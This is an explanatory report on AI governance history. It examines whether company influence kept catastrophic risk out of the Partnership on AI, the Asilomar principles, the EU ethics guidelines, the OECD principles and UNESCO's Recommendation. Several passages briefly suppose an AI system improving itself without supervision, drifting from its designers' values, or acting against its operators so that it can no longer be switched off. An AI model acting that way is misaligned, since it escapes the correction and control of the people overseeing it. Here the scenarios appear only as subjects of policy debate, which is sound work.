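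In May 2017 the Partnership announced 22 new members, 14 of them non-profits. These included the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre with a £10 million charitable grant. A later list of partners also includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on making advanced AI pursue what people want.

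Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute chose to concentrate on the safety theme. Outside the Partnership, it had already written papers on interruptibility with DeepMind, one of the founding companies. Interruptibility is a central part of the control problem, and the institute had raised it with the White House.

The safety working group first met at Microsoft's San Francisco offices on 24 May 2018, a year after the institute joined. It was the last of the Partnership's first three working groups to start, although safety was the first theme. According to Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018), the group's co-chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft.

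The group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), describes safety as both an urgent short-term question and a "pressing longer-term question". The short-term part names medicine, transport and computer security, while the longer-term part concerns foundations for technologies that are "safe, predictable, and trustworthy" as they become more capable. The charter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Its list of topics is explicitly open-ended, so members could have worked on these risks, but nobody had been assigned to.

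Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI* describes the programme's later work, including SafeLife, a simulated environment in which researchers train AI agents to complete tasks without destroying things around them. Avoiding such side effects was one of the problems in Amodei's "Concrete Problems" paper. The programme also supported the AI Incident Database, which helps people learn from past failures but can't include unprecedented catastrophes.

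In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations on how researchers should anticipate harm before they release their work. Meta cited them when it released a large language model. The programme later worked on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. This is serious safety work, and some of it bears on loss of control, but a policymaker reading it would have learned little about why anyone feared human extinction.

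The Partnership had access to policymakers. Lyons, who had handled the public comments at the White House, became its executive director and testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on AI and public policy (Lyons, 2018). The Partnership does not consider itself a lobbying organisation, but it offers to be a resource for officials.

### Why Access Now left

The best-documented complaint about company power in the Partnership came from Access Now, a group that defends human rights online and was worried about present-day harms. It had joined hoping to set standards and create ways to hold companies to account. It had already warned in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles needed binding safeguards. Access Now announced its resignation on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member.

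In its letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to the Partnership's publications. Access Now wanted bans on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that a body whose members held "radically differing views" would never support them.

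The letter describes a general problem with working by consensus among companies and their critics, though it does not accuse companies of vetoing a text or mention catastrophic risk. Demands that some members would reject tend to be dropped, whether they concern street cameras or machines that nobody can switch off. If this is partly why the Partnership's texts were mild about catastrophe, companies could have had this effect without any special hostility to the subject, just by being numerous enough to make strong language about anything difficult to agree on.

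### Who paid for Asilomar and who spoke

The Future of Life Institute held its Beneficial AI conference from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for researchers it funded. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists five sponsors. The individual sponsors were Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas. The other two were the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an academic research centre.

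No company was listed as a sponsor, but the conference had ties to industry. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and had co-founded OpenAI. Tallinn had co-founded Skype and had invested in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The conference's seven-member scientific organising committee included Horvitz of Microsoft, Rossi of IBM and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

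The main conference had five half-day sessions. Friday was mostly about economics and Sunday morning about law, policy and ethics. Saturday morning was about human-level AI, and the afternoon session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Shane Legg of DeepMind, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks that afternoon. Musk, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil of Google then joined a panel on what might happen if people succeeded in building AGI. At the workshop before the conference, Amodei and others had discussed what could go wrong with AGI.

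Two of the three individual sponsors therefore spoke in the session on superintelligence. If Coca-Cola had paid for a nutrition congress and its executives had spoken in the main session, critics would ask how they got there, and the same question applies to donors who fear catastrophe. In this case, the sponsors probably spoke because they and the organisers already agreed. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which was very unlikely to leave out its main subject.

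The programme also made the subject easier for sceptics to approach. The blogger Scott Alexander attended, and his *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes the event as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The afternoon on superintelligence came in the middle of several days on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms. Sceptical researchers could say they had come for the other sessions, and then hear prominent colleagues call for an end to the taboo.

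One speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, while the professor was secretly studying it too. This is only an anecdote, and no sponsor was involved, but it closely fits the rule of anticipated reactions, because each kept quiet for fear of an objection that the other would not have made. If many academics behaved this way, officials in 2016 may have heard expert opinion that was more dismissive than what experts privately thought.

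### Twenty-three principles

The conference's main output was a set of principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute reviewed existing reports, compiled a long list of views from them and then produced a shorter draft. It surveyed attendees before they arrived and revised the draft. At the conference, small groups proposed changes, additions and sometimes several versions of the same principle. All attendees then recorded which versions they supported, and the institute kept only those with at least 90% support.

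Five of the 23 come under the heading "Longer-term Issues" in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

- Since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's future capabilities.
- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and needs care and resources to match.
- Risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact.
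- AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures".
- Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

Company employees could probably have stopped any of these principles. The attendee list has about 160 names, so if everyone voted, around 17 people could have kept a principle below 90%. The two programmes include about that many speakers who worked for or ran companies, even without OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Some of these speakers also had posts at safety institutes, and there is no breakdown of the votes. But Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Apple all had people on the programme, and the company attendees as a group either supported the language on catastrophic risk or did not oppose it in large numbers.

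The wording made the principle easy to support. Expected impact is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In 2017 there were about 7.5 billion people, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would calculate an expected loss of 7,500 lives, and someone who put it at one in ten would calculate 750 million. Both could sign the principle while wanting levels of effort that differed by a factor of 100,000.

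The principles also place little burden on companies. None of them requires a licence, an inspection or a law, and the principle on self-improving systems does not define "strict" or name anyone to enforce it. Slate Star Codex called most of the 23 "generic platitudes" and suggested that the conference created an appearance of agreement on safety research that did not depend entirely on actual agreement. During the lunch discussions, people at some tables nearly came to blows, while people at others rolled their eyes.

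The clearest objection among the comments the institute published came from Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles. He agreed that people should avoid unjustified assumptions about AI's limits, but he was bothered by the hint that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which he thought distracted from job losses and other near-term problems. He also worried much more about deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans, than about loss of control, with a system deciding to do so by itself. IBM's Guruduth Banavar chose to comment on privacy, and Rossi on the alignment of AI with human values.

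The institute later counted 5,720 signatories. Wikipedia's article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, with Musk, Hassabis, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI among the best known. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) reproduces the principles, including the one on existential risk.

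Attendance was by invitation, and people with unusual proposals about long-term safety could be left out. Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had attended the institute's previous conference in 2015, was not invited. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, he wrote that he or either of two colleagues could have argued for a strong principle on transparency about the purpose and methods of advanced AI.

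Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue more broadly that the institute used an invitation-only meeting to promote longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future, and to strengthen industry's control over AI policy. They wrongly put attendance at over 1,000 and wrongly name Whittaker as a conspicuously absent critic, although the attendee list includes her. They also describe the conference as focused on doomsday speculation, but 18 of the 23 principles come under other headings, and speakers included the heads of human rights work on weapons and civil liberties.

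Their point about invitations is stronger. The institute and its committee decided who would take part in Asilomar, and the public had no say in the agenda or the text. The Partnership was just as closed. Because the participants at Asilomar were selected this way, the principles are weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

### The UN summit in Geneva

The AI for Good Global Summit took place from 7 to 9 June 2017. Its hosts were the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, and the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions. Its main purpose was to find ways to use AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets on matters such as poverty, hunger, health and education. The summit became an annual event, and in 2025 there was a dispute over one of its keynotes.

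The ITU, the UN agency hosting the summit, had ties to industry because companies can join it alongside governments. XPRIZE also had an industry tie, since IBM was backing its $5 million AI competition. A few weeks before the summit, XPRIZE joined the Partnership on AI, in the same group of new members as the Future of Humanity Institute and the UN children's agency, UNICEF. The UN also had contacts with the Asilomar group. Irakli Beridze of the UN's crime and justice research institute had spoken on a policy panel at Asilomar.

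The summit's purpose led it to focus on development, just as the words "in the Near-Term" had limited AI Now's scope the year before. There was therefore reason to expect little discussion of extinction, whoever paid for the summit. Testing for company influence as well would require comparing the summit's sponsors with the content of its sessions and final report. Its hosts and purpose alone are not enough evidence for that test, so this section's comparison has to rest mainly on the Partnership and Asilomar.

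### What separates the agendas

The Partnership and Asilomar involved many of the same people. Half of the Partnership's 12 board members had a role at Asilomar, as did its co-chair Suleyman, who spoke there about jobs.

| Member of the Partnership's board, January 2017 | Role at Asilomar |
|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Scientific organising committee |
| Francesca Rossi, IBM | Scientific organising committee; spoke on value learning and ethics |
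| Yann LeCun, Facebook | Spoke on human-level AI |
| Tom Gruber, Apple | Panel on human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, OpenAI | Panels on what could go wrong with AGI and on technical research |
| Subbarao Kambhampati, AAAI | Panel on policy and governance |
| Greg Corrado, Ralf Herbrich, Deirdre Mulligan, Carol Rose, Eric Sears, Jason Furman | None listed |

Many of the same experts took part in both projects within a few months, yet the two projects produced very different texts. Company researchers were willing to discuss catastrophic risk, since they helped to plan a conference with an afternoon on superintelligence. Expert opinion was also open enough for a respectable meeting to include the subject.

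Intellectual community is a better explanation if it means the people who set the questions. At Asilomar, those people had founded an institute to reduce large-scale risks. The Partnership's founders were research leaders at companies already selling AI, and they wanted best practices and a better-informed public. Bostrom's institute could contribute to the Partnership, but it joined after the founders had chosen the themes.

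Purpose therefore seems to explain the difference best. The Carnegie Mellon workshop of 2016 followed the same pattern, since its engineers had asked how to make systems safe enough to use. But the companies that paid for the Partnership also chose its purpose, and the donors at Asilomar shared the organisers' concerns, so these two cases cannot show whether money or purpose mattered more. A company-funded meeting run by safety researchers, or a donor-funded one about putting AI to use, would be more informative.

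Asilomar also differed from the Partnership in that company employees signed as individuals, and the organisers discouraged detailed reports of who had said what. The Partnership's tenets were commitments by its members, including some of the largest companies in the world. Researchers could tell colleagues that superintelligence deserved careful planning without consequences for their employer, but the same sentence in a corporate commitment might have worried customers and drawn regulators' attention. Companies could have kept the subject out of their joint texts for that reason, even while their own scientists discussed it in public.

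## 2018–2019: how the EU expert group dropped long-term risks

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Companies held many of the seats. The group published a draft in December 2018 with a section on long-term risks, and a final version in April 2019 that omitted most of that section. Both texts are public, and several members described the group's arguments between the two versions, so this is the best-documented case from before 2023 of a policy group deciding to write less about long-term risks.

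The Commission ran the group, so companies supported it with their employees' time. The group's entry in the Commission's register, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows that the Commission wanted guidelines on issues such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and privacy. It also asked for advice on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities". The list did not include loss of control, though nothing in the mandate ruled it out.

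The exercise also had a commercial purpose. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) presents ethics as inspiration for "a unique brand of AI" that would help Europe compete. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, shared this hope despite being a critic of industry. He told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic idea was exactly right, since trustworthy technology might give Europe an advantage over Silicon Valley and China.

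### Who had a seat

The Commission chose 52 members from about 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The members' employers included Google, IBM, BMW, Bosch and SAP. Jaan Tallinn, one of the Asilomar donors, was also a member, so the Commission had not excluded people who worried about superintelligence.

The published counts of industry members differ. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) listed 23 members from companies and only four philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta also counted 23 members from companies and four experts in ethics, but their industry total was 26 because they included lobbying associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a larger total membership. The Commission's own figures are in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of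 the European Commission*, the reply of the commissioner Thierry Breton (2022) to a parliamentary question.

| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, March 2019 | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 | No separate figure |
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26, including 23 from companies | No total | 10 | No separate figure |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
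| Breton, final membership | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

When members left during the group's two years, the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, so EUobserver may have counted everyone who held a seat at any point. The gap between 23 and 26 comes from the trade associations. Metzinger's three categories add up to 52, so he must have counted the association representatives in another category, presumably civil society. That would leave at most seven members representing consumers, workers and civil rights, close to the six in the two later counts. Industry's share was between 44% and 50% on all of these figures.

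The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive who sat on SAP's supervisory board. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because a smaller union gave up its own. Breton justified the group's makeup by saying that it also had to advise on investment and needed to hear from companies of different types and sizes.

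EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members also belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Andrea Renda held a chair at the College of Europe that Google paid for. Google and Microsoft funded Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. Both men denied that the funding affected their work on the group. Breton wrote that experts who applied in a personal capacity had declared their interests and that the Commission had checked them. The Commission refused to release the declarations to EUobserver because they contained personal data.

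### The draft's section on longer-term concerns

The draft of 18 December 2018 had a section on "critical concerns", with five parts. The first four covered identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, public authorities scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was called "Potential longer-term concerns". In a note at the top of the section on critical concerns, the High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledged that its members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. The group added a second note to section 5.5 alone, describing that part as "highly controversial".

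Section 5.5 is a single paragraph with four footnotes. It begins by conceding that all current AI works only in specific domains and needs human engineers to specify its targets. Some future developments might be very unlikely, the group continued, but could do very great harm. It gave three examples:

- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. A footnote warns that this could create large amounts of suffering in the machines themselves.
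- **Artificial moral agents**, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them. These could make it harder to keep humans responsible for what happens.
- **Self-improving AGI**, which builds a more powerful successor without supervision.

Only the footnote on the third example describes something close to loss of control. In that scenario, even if designers carefully gave the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that those values lasted through self-improvement, as each generation of machines designed the next. MIRI had raised a different worry with the White House in 2016, that a system might have the wrong goals from the start.

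The group recommended only that people keep such risks in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. In another footnote, it explains that nobody can compute the probability of a "black swan", an event so rare that people may never have observed one. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's suggestion that the probability may be very low, but it is also a good reason for the recommendation, because research that would make an estimate possible may be worth funding.

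Even this draft was milder than the White House report of 2016. It did not mention extinction, and it would have placed very few demands on companies. Two of its three examples also had little to do with catastrophe. A member who thought conscious machines were science fiction might have rejected the whole paragraph because of those examples, even if they would have accepted a sentence on keeping advanced AI under control.

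### What was left in April

The consultation on the draft closed on 1 February 2019 and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group presented the final version on 8 April. Klöver and Fanta reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely" and that only a footnote remained. According to the footnote, as they quote it, some members thought that strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could be examples of "such long-term risks", but "many others consider this unrealistic".

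Their description slightly overstates the cut. The word "such" refers back to the main text, where the final guidelines keep a few general sentences about longer-term concerns. The group removed the examples from the main text, along with the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its designers' values. A policymaker reading the final version could learn that some members worried about superintelligence, but not why.

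This matches the account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission. She wrote that members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but disagreed sharply about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. They discussed this more than any other point, and argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the guidelines.

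Section 5.5 of the draft conceded that its scenarios might be very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify some research. Calling the scenarios unrealistic is therefore a weak objection. A better argument for cutting the examples was that the group was writing practical guidance, with a checklist for people who build and use AI, and a paragraph on self-improving AGI doesn't help a bank that wants to automate its loan decisions. But that argument would also have applied to lethal autonomous weapons, which stayed in the document.

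### What the companies wanted removed

The clearest reports of company pressure concern "red lines", uses of AI that the group would rule out completely. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. Examples from their workshops included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise, according to Klöver and Fanta.

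According to Metzinger, the chair then told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He told EUobserver that industry representatives had said "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" came out, and that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI generally. DigitalEurope is a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

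These accounts come from two critics of industry, but the drafts support part of what they said. In *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, the law firm Freshfields compared the December draft with an earlier, leaked one. The leaked draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". By December the group had changed this to "critical concerns". Section 5.5 was still in the December draft, so its removal was a separate decision, made months later.

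Metzinger's list went beyond present uses. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that it also covered, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. When industry members got rid of red lines, they therefore also got rid of a possible ban on something close to loss of control. But nobody reports that they singled out this item. They objected to calling any use non-negotiable, and several of the other items were products that companies were already selling or could expect to sell soon.

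Company members did not get everything they wanted. Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, but the group refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told EUobserver that there was nothing wrong with the guidelines themselves, but that people were angry about what Google did in practice.

### Who objected to section 5.5

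Klöver and Fanta name two people who wanted the long-term section removed, both academics. They report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document.

This detail is more credible because it appears in an article whose headline accuses industry of defusing the guidelines. The article's main sources were Metzinger, who had argued for the long-term section, and other members of the group. If company lobbyists had led the opposition to section 5.5, the article would have been the obvious place to report it.

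Smuha independently supports this account, writing that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". As coordinator, she had an interest in defending a process that critics were calling captured by industry. But she was present for the arguments and had no obvious reason to protect companies on this point in particular. She wrote "often", so some disputes may have divided by stakeholder group.

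The two academics, Floridi and Dignum, had more influence than most members. The group took the draft's five ethical principles from a 2018 paper they had written with 11 co-authors, so if they had then walked out, it would have lost two people who had helped to write the principles it was recommending. For the paper, they had compared six earlier sets of principles, including those from Asilomar and the Partnership on AI. The Asilomar principles covered longer-term issues, but none of the draft's five is specifically about them. The group valued this approach because it captured "most of the principles" that others had proposed, but choosing principles by common ground usually leaves out subjects that only a few documents raise.

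The timetable also gave them leverage. Metzinger's slides show that the last meeting was scheduled for 18 and 19 March and that the group's text was due on 20 March. The group worked by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed. With hours left, it was much easier to move a disputed subject into a footnote than to settle it. Smuha argued that consensus prevented any one group from imposing its views, which is true, but it also made threats to leave more effective. Industry members reportedly made such a threat to oppose red lines, and two academics reportedly made one to oppose section 5.5.

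Klöver and Fanta do not give Dignum's or Floridi's reasons. The two academics may have thought the scenarios implausible, feared that including them would make the rest of the document look unserious, or wanted to keep attention on present-day harms. Any of these motives would support the second explanation (expert opinion) or the third (the organisers' priorities) over company influence.

Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change anyone's mind, but that academics critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for their funding. Floridi could therefore have held his opinion sincerely while Google's funding helped make it influential.

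It is unclear, however, whether Google would have wanted this opinion. Google owned DeepMind, whose chief executive had joined a panel on AGI at Asilomar, and section 5.5 would have cost the company almost nothing. EUobserver's article discusses Floridi's funding at some length but not Dignum's, so the funding explanation may apply only to Floridi.

### Trade associations and the consultation

In DIGITALEUROPE's statement *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result "a breakthrough", praised the group's diversity and welcomed the plan to test the checklist with companies and governments. She mentioned the risks of misuse of AI, but neither red lines nor long-term risks. This is only weak evidence of the association's position, since it may have had no view on section 5.5, or may have been content with the outcome and seen no reason to bring it up.

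The draft had specifically asked for views on section 5.5, so the public consultation could have shown whether opposition to it came mainly from companies. Smuha described the replies as contradictory and called the question of whether to include AGI and artificial moral agents at all the "most blatant example" of division. She wrote that respondents were split on this in the same way as the group, but she did not break the replies down by type of respondent.

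Organisations with no commercial interest had varied priorities. The Protestant Church in Germany (EKD, 2019) complained that the draft gave concrete examples of AI's opportunities but was unspecific about its risks, and called it "business-friendly". The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group* (2019). Its summary is about methods, such as learning from cybersecurity experts and promoting a culture of responsibility among researchers, rather than a defence of section 5.5.

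Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician outside the group, tried to save the long-term material. He wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger had worked together on text for the guidelines late in the process, and that none of it reached the final version.

### What would change this reading

The evidence so far suggests that companies fought over prohibitions and that academics led the reported opposition to the long-term section. This conclusion relies heavily on one press article and the coordinator's memory, and several kinds of evidence could overturn it.

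The footnote is a reason for caution because it attributes the view that the risks were unrealistic to "many others", which means more than two academics. Some of those others very probably came from companies, which held about half the seats. Minutes of the meetings in February and March 2019 might show that company members opposed section 5.5 as firmly as Dignum and Floridi, and that the journalists named those two only because they were well known. A record of who supported the section would be equally useful. If Tallinn and other members from business defended it while most academics opposed it, the case against company influence as the explanation would be much stronger.

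Correspondence could be more useful than minutes, because a message about section 5.5 from a technology company to either academic, like the emails in the Coca-Cola case, would point to company influence. Evidence that the Commission chose academics for their friendliness to industry would also point to it, but only if it showed that those academics were more sceptical about AGI than the ones the Commission turned down.

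Dignum or Floridi could also deny the threat or explain it. If they objected only to the passages on consciousness and moral agents, and would have accepted a paragraph on losing control of AI, the group's decision to move everything into a footnote would need another explanation, possibly company pressure.

### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger became the best-known critic of the guidelines he had helped to write. In his March slides, he defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policymaking and regulation. He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and "short-sighted", and listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the issues they left unsolved. He also considered them much better than anything China or the United States had.

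In his *Tagesspiegel* article, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts, Metzinger wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" and that the story of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets. In the excerpts, he does not claim that industry removed the long-term risks to protect those markets.

Some evidence suggests that the exercise delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time, and that the suspension suited DigitalEurope's members. But Smuha pointed out that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines from the start, and that the same experts recommended in June 2019 that it consider binding rules, including mandatory audits for some systems. The Commission proposed a law, the AI Act, in April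 2021, and according to EUobserver it used five of the guidelines' seven requirements. If companies had hoped that ethics guidelines would replace regulation, they only delayed it by about two years.

Ethics washing also does not explain the loss of section 5.5 very well. A company that wanted a long, harmless debate would have had little reason to object to a paragraph on conscious machines and distant superintelligence that contained no rules, only a call for more research. Red lines on facial recognition threatened its business much more.

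Metzinger's solution was to give universities a larger role. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders they should take the debate "out of the hands of the industry", and in his slides he proposed spending an eighth of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across universities. He too had an interest, since he represented the European University Association on the group. A more academic group might well have produced a tougher text on red lines, but it would have been much less likely to keep section 5.5, because the only members reported to have threatened to leave over that section were academics.

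Long-term risks soon became less prominent even in Metzinger's own criticism. In April 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher on the group, reviewed the Commission's next policy paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article for Tagesspiegel Background. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They objected to the Commission paper's crude division between high-risk and low-risk sectors, its omission of autonomous weapons and its neglect of ethics education, but did not mention AGI.

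## 2019–2021: principles written by the OECD, UNESCO and other international bodies

Governments adopted AI principles at the OECD in May 2019, six weeks after the EU expert group presented its guidelines. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the World Economic Forum also had groups working on AI policy in this period.

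Companies' access to these bodies varied widely. They funded the World Economic Forum and helped lead its AI council, held a minority of the seats on the OECD's expert group, and had no vote when states negotiated at UNESCO. If companies were keeping catastrophic risk out of policy texts, it should appear more often in texts from bodies where they had less access.

### The OECD's expert group

The OECD wrote its principles in two stages, according to the drafting history in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 a committee of governments, now called the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's final document into a draft recommendation and approved it in March. Forty-two countries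 adopted the principles on 22 May, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), and G20 leaders welcomed a version of them in June.

Companies therefore had seats at the first stage, while governments controlled the second. The OECD's published membership list names 55 people, 33 of whom represented governments or the European Commission. The OECD's official business committee had four seats, filled by one person from IBM, one from Microsoft and two whose employers the list does not give. Civil society and trade unions had two seats each, and the technical community had one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including people from DeepMind, the Canadian company Element AI, a Deutsche Telekom laboratory and the software company Cosmo Tech.

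Eight members of the OECD's group had company ties, or nine counting Jack Clark of OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. Nine members made up 16% of the group, compared with between 44% and 50% of the EU's group. A South Korean vice-minister chaired the OECD's group, and officials and public-sector researchers moderated its two subgroups. The OECD thanked a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry for hosting meetings.

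OpenAI and DeepMind were openly trying to build AGI, so their staff were among the members most likely to have thought about it. Nobody on the list represented the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute. The organisers could have given one of the 13 invitations to a strong advocate for work on catastrophic risk if they had wanted one.

### What the safety clause covered

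The 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety had three parts, which the OECD (2024) quoted in a report to ministers. The first was that AI systems should work properly throughout their lives and not "pose unreasonable safety risk" under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The second was traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that people can analyse what a system did. The third was continuous management of risks, including those related to privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

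The clause was worded broadly enough to include a catastrophe, since a system that killed millions of people would pose an unreasonable safety risk. But it mentioned neither AGI nor loss of control, and most of the listed conditions assumed that a person was using or misusing the system. A system that acted against its operators' wishes would have had to come under "other adverse conditions". The clause also did not call for any means of switching a system off. The principle on human rights came closest to human control, giving "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard.

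At least one member of the expert group had publicly supported stricter guidelines. In November 2018 Marc Rotenberg, who led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged OECD countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI. More than 200 experts and 50 non-governmental organisations had endorsed them, according to EPIC (2018). The last of the 12 guidelines would require an institution to terminate an AI system if people could no longer control it.

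This rule about loss of control came from privacy campaigners rather than from people known for worrying about superintelligence. Governments left it out of the 2019 principles. Company delegates may have disliked a duty to shut down products, or officials may have found it too specific for a short text that had to suit dozens of countries. In its summary of the group's deliberations, the OECD mentions a common definition of AI systems and a description of their life cycle, but no dispute over termination.

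USCIB, an association of American companies that trade internationally, applauded the principles for putting human-centred values at the core of AI deployment. It would probably have been less enthusiastic about a duty to terminate, but its approval does not show that companies kept such a duty out of the principles.

### UNESCO's experts and the state negotiation

In March 2020, UNESCO appointed 24 people, whom it described as independent experts, to write the first draft of its Recommendation (UNESCO, 2020). The description suggests that they did not represent companies, although some may have had research grants or other ties.

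The experts worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by mid-May. Other UN bodies then sent joint comments. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* lists the agencies for food, labour, migration, children and human rights among the contributors. Each agency was already dealing with present-day problems that it could add to the draft. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed in September.

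States took over in 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records about 300 participants, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States, which had left UNESCO, was an observer. The Netherlands and Kuwait gave money for the first session, a Saudi foundation supported Arabic interpretation, and Japan helped pay for the second. The rapporteur mentions no company funding.

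Vică, Voinea and Uszkai (2021), in *The emperor is naked*, describe the first session, in which one of them took part as an expert. The draft had 141 articles, and states had sent in almost 1,000 pages of comments and amendments. Delegates could proceed only by consensus. Some wanted international human rights law to be the only universal basis for the text, while others wanted ethics to cover matters that the law did not. Delegates argued for nearly a day about an article on trade-offs between values, partly because lawyers, diplomats and ethicists understood the word "trade-off" differently.

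Vică and colleagues report no argument about AGI or catastrophic risk, but their account covers only the April session, so there may have been one at another session. Superintelligence would have been hard to introduce in a process that could spend a day on trade-offs, because a sceptical delegation could have held up the passage without any help from a company.

They also reject the idea that states are more disinterested than companies. They call the negotiation "moral diplomacy", meaning the use of moral language to advance economic and political interests. In their view, diplomats had removed, or could remove, almost everything ethically "revolutionary" from such a document. They were bothered by the lack of any discussion of who holds power over AI.

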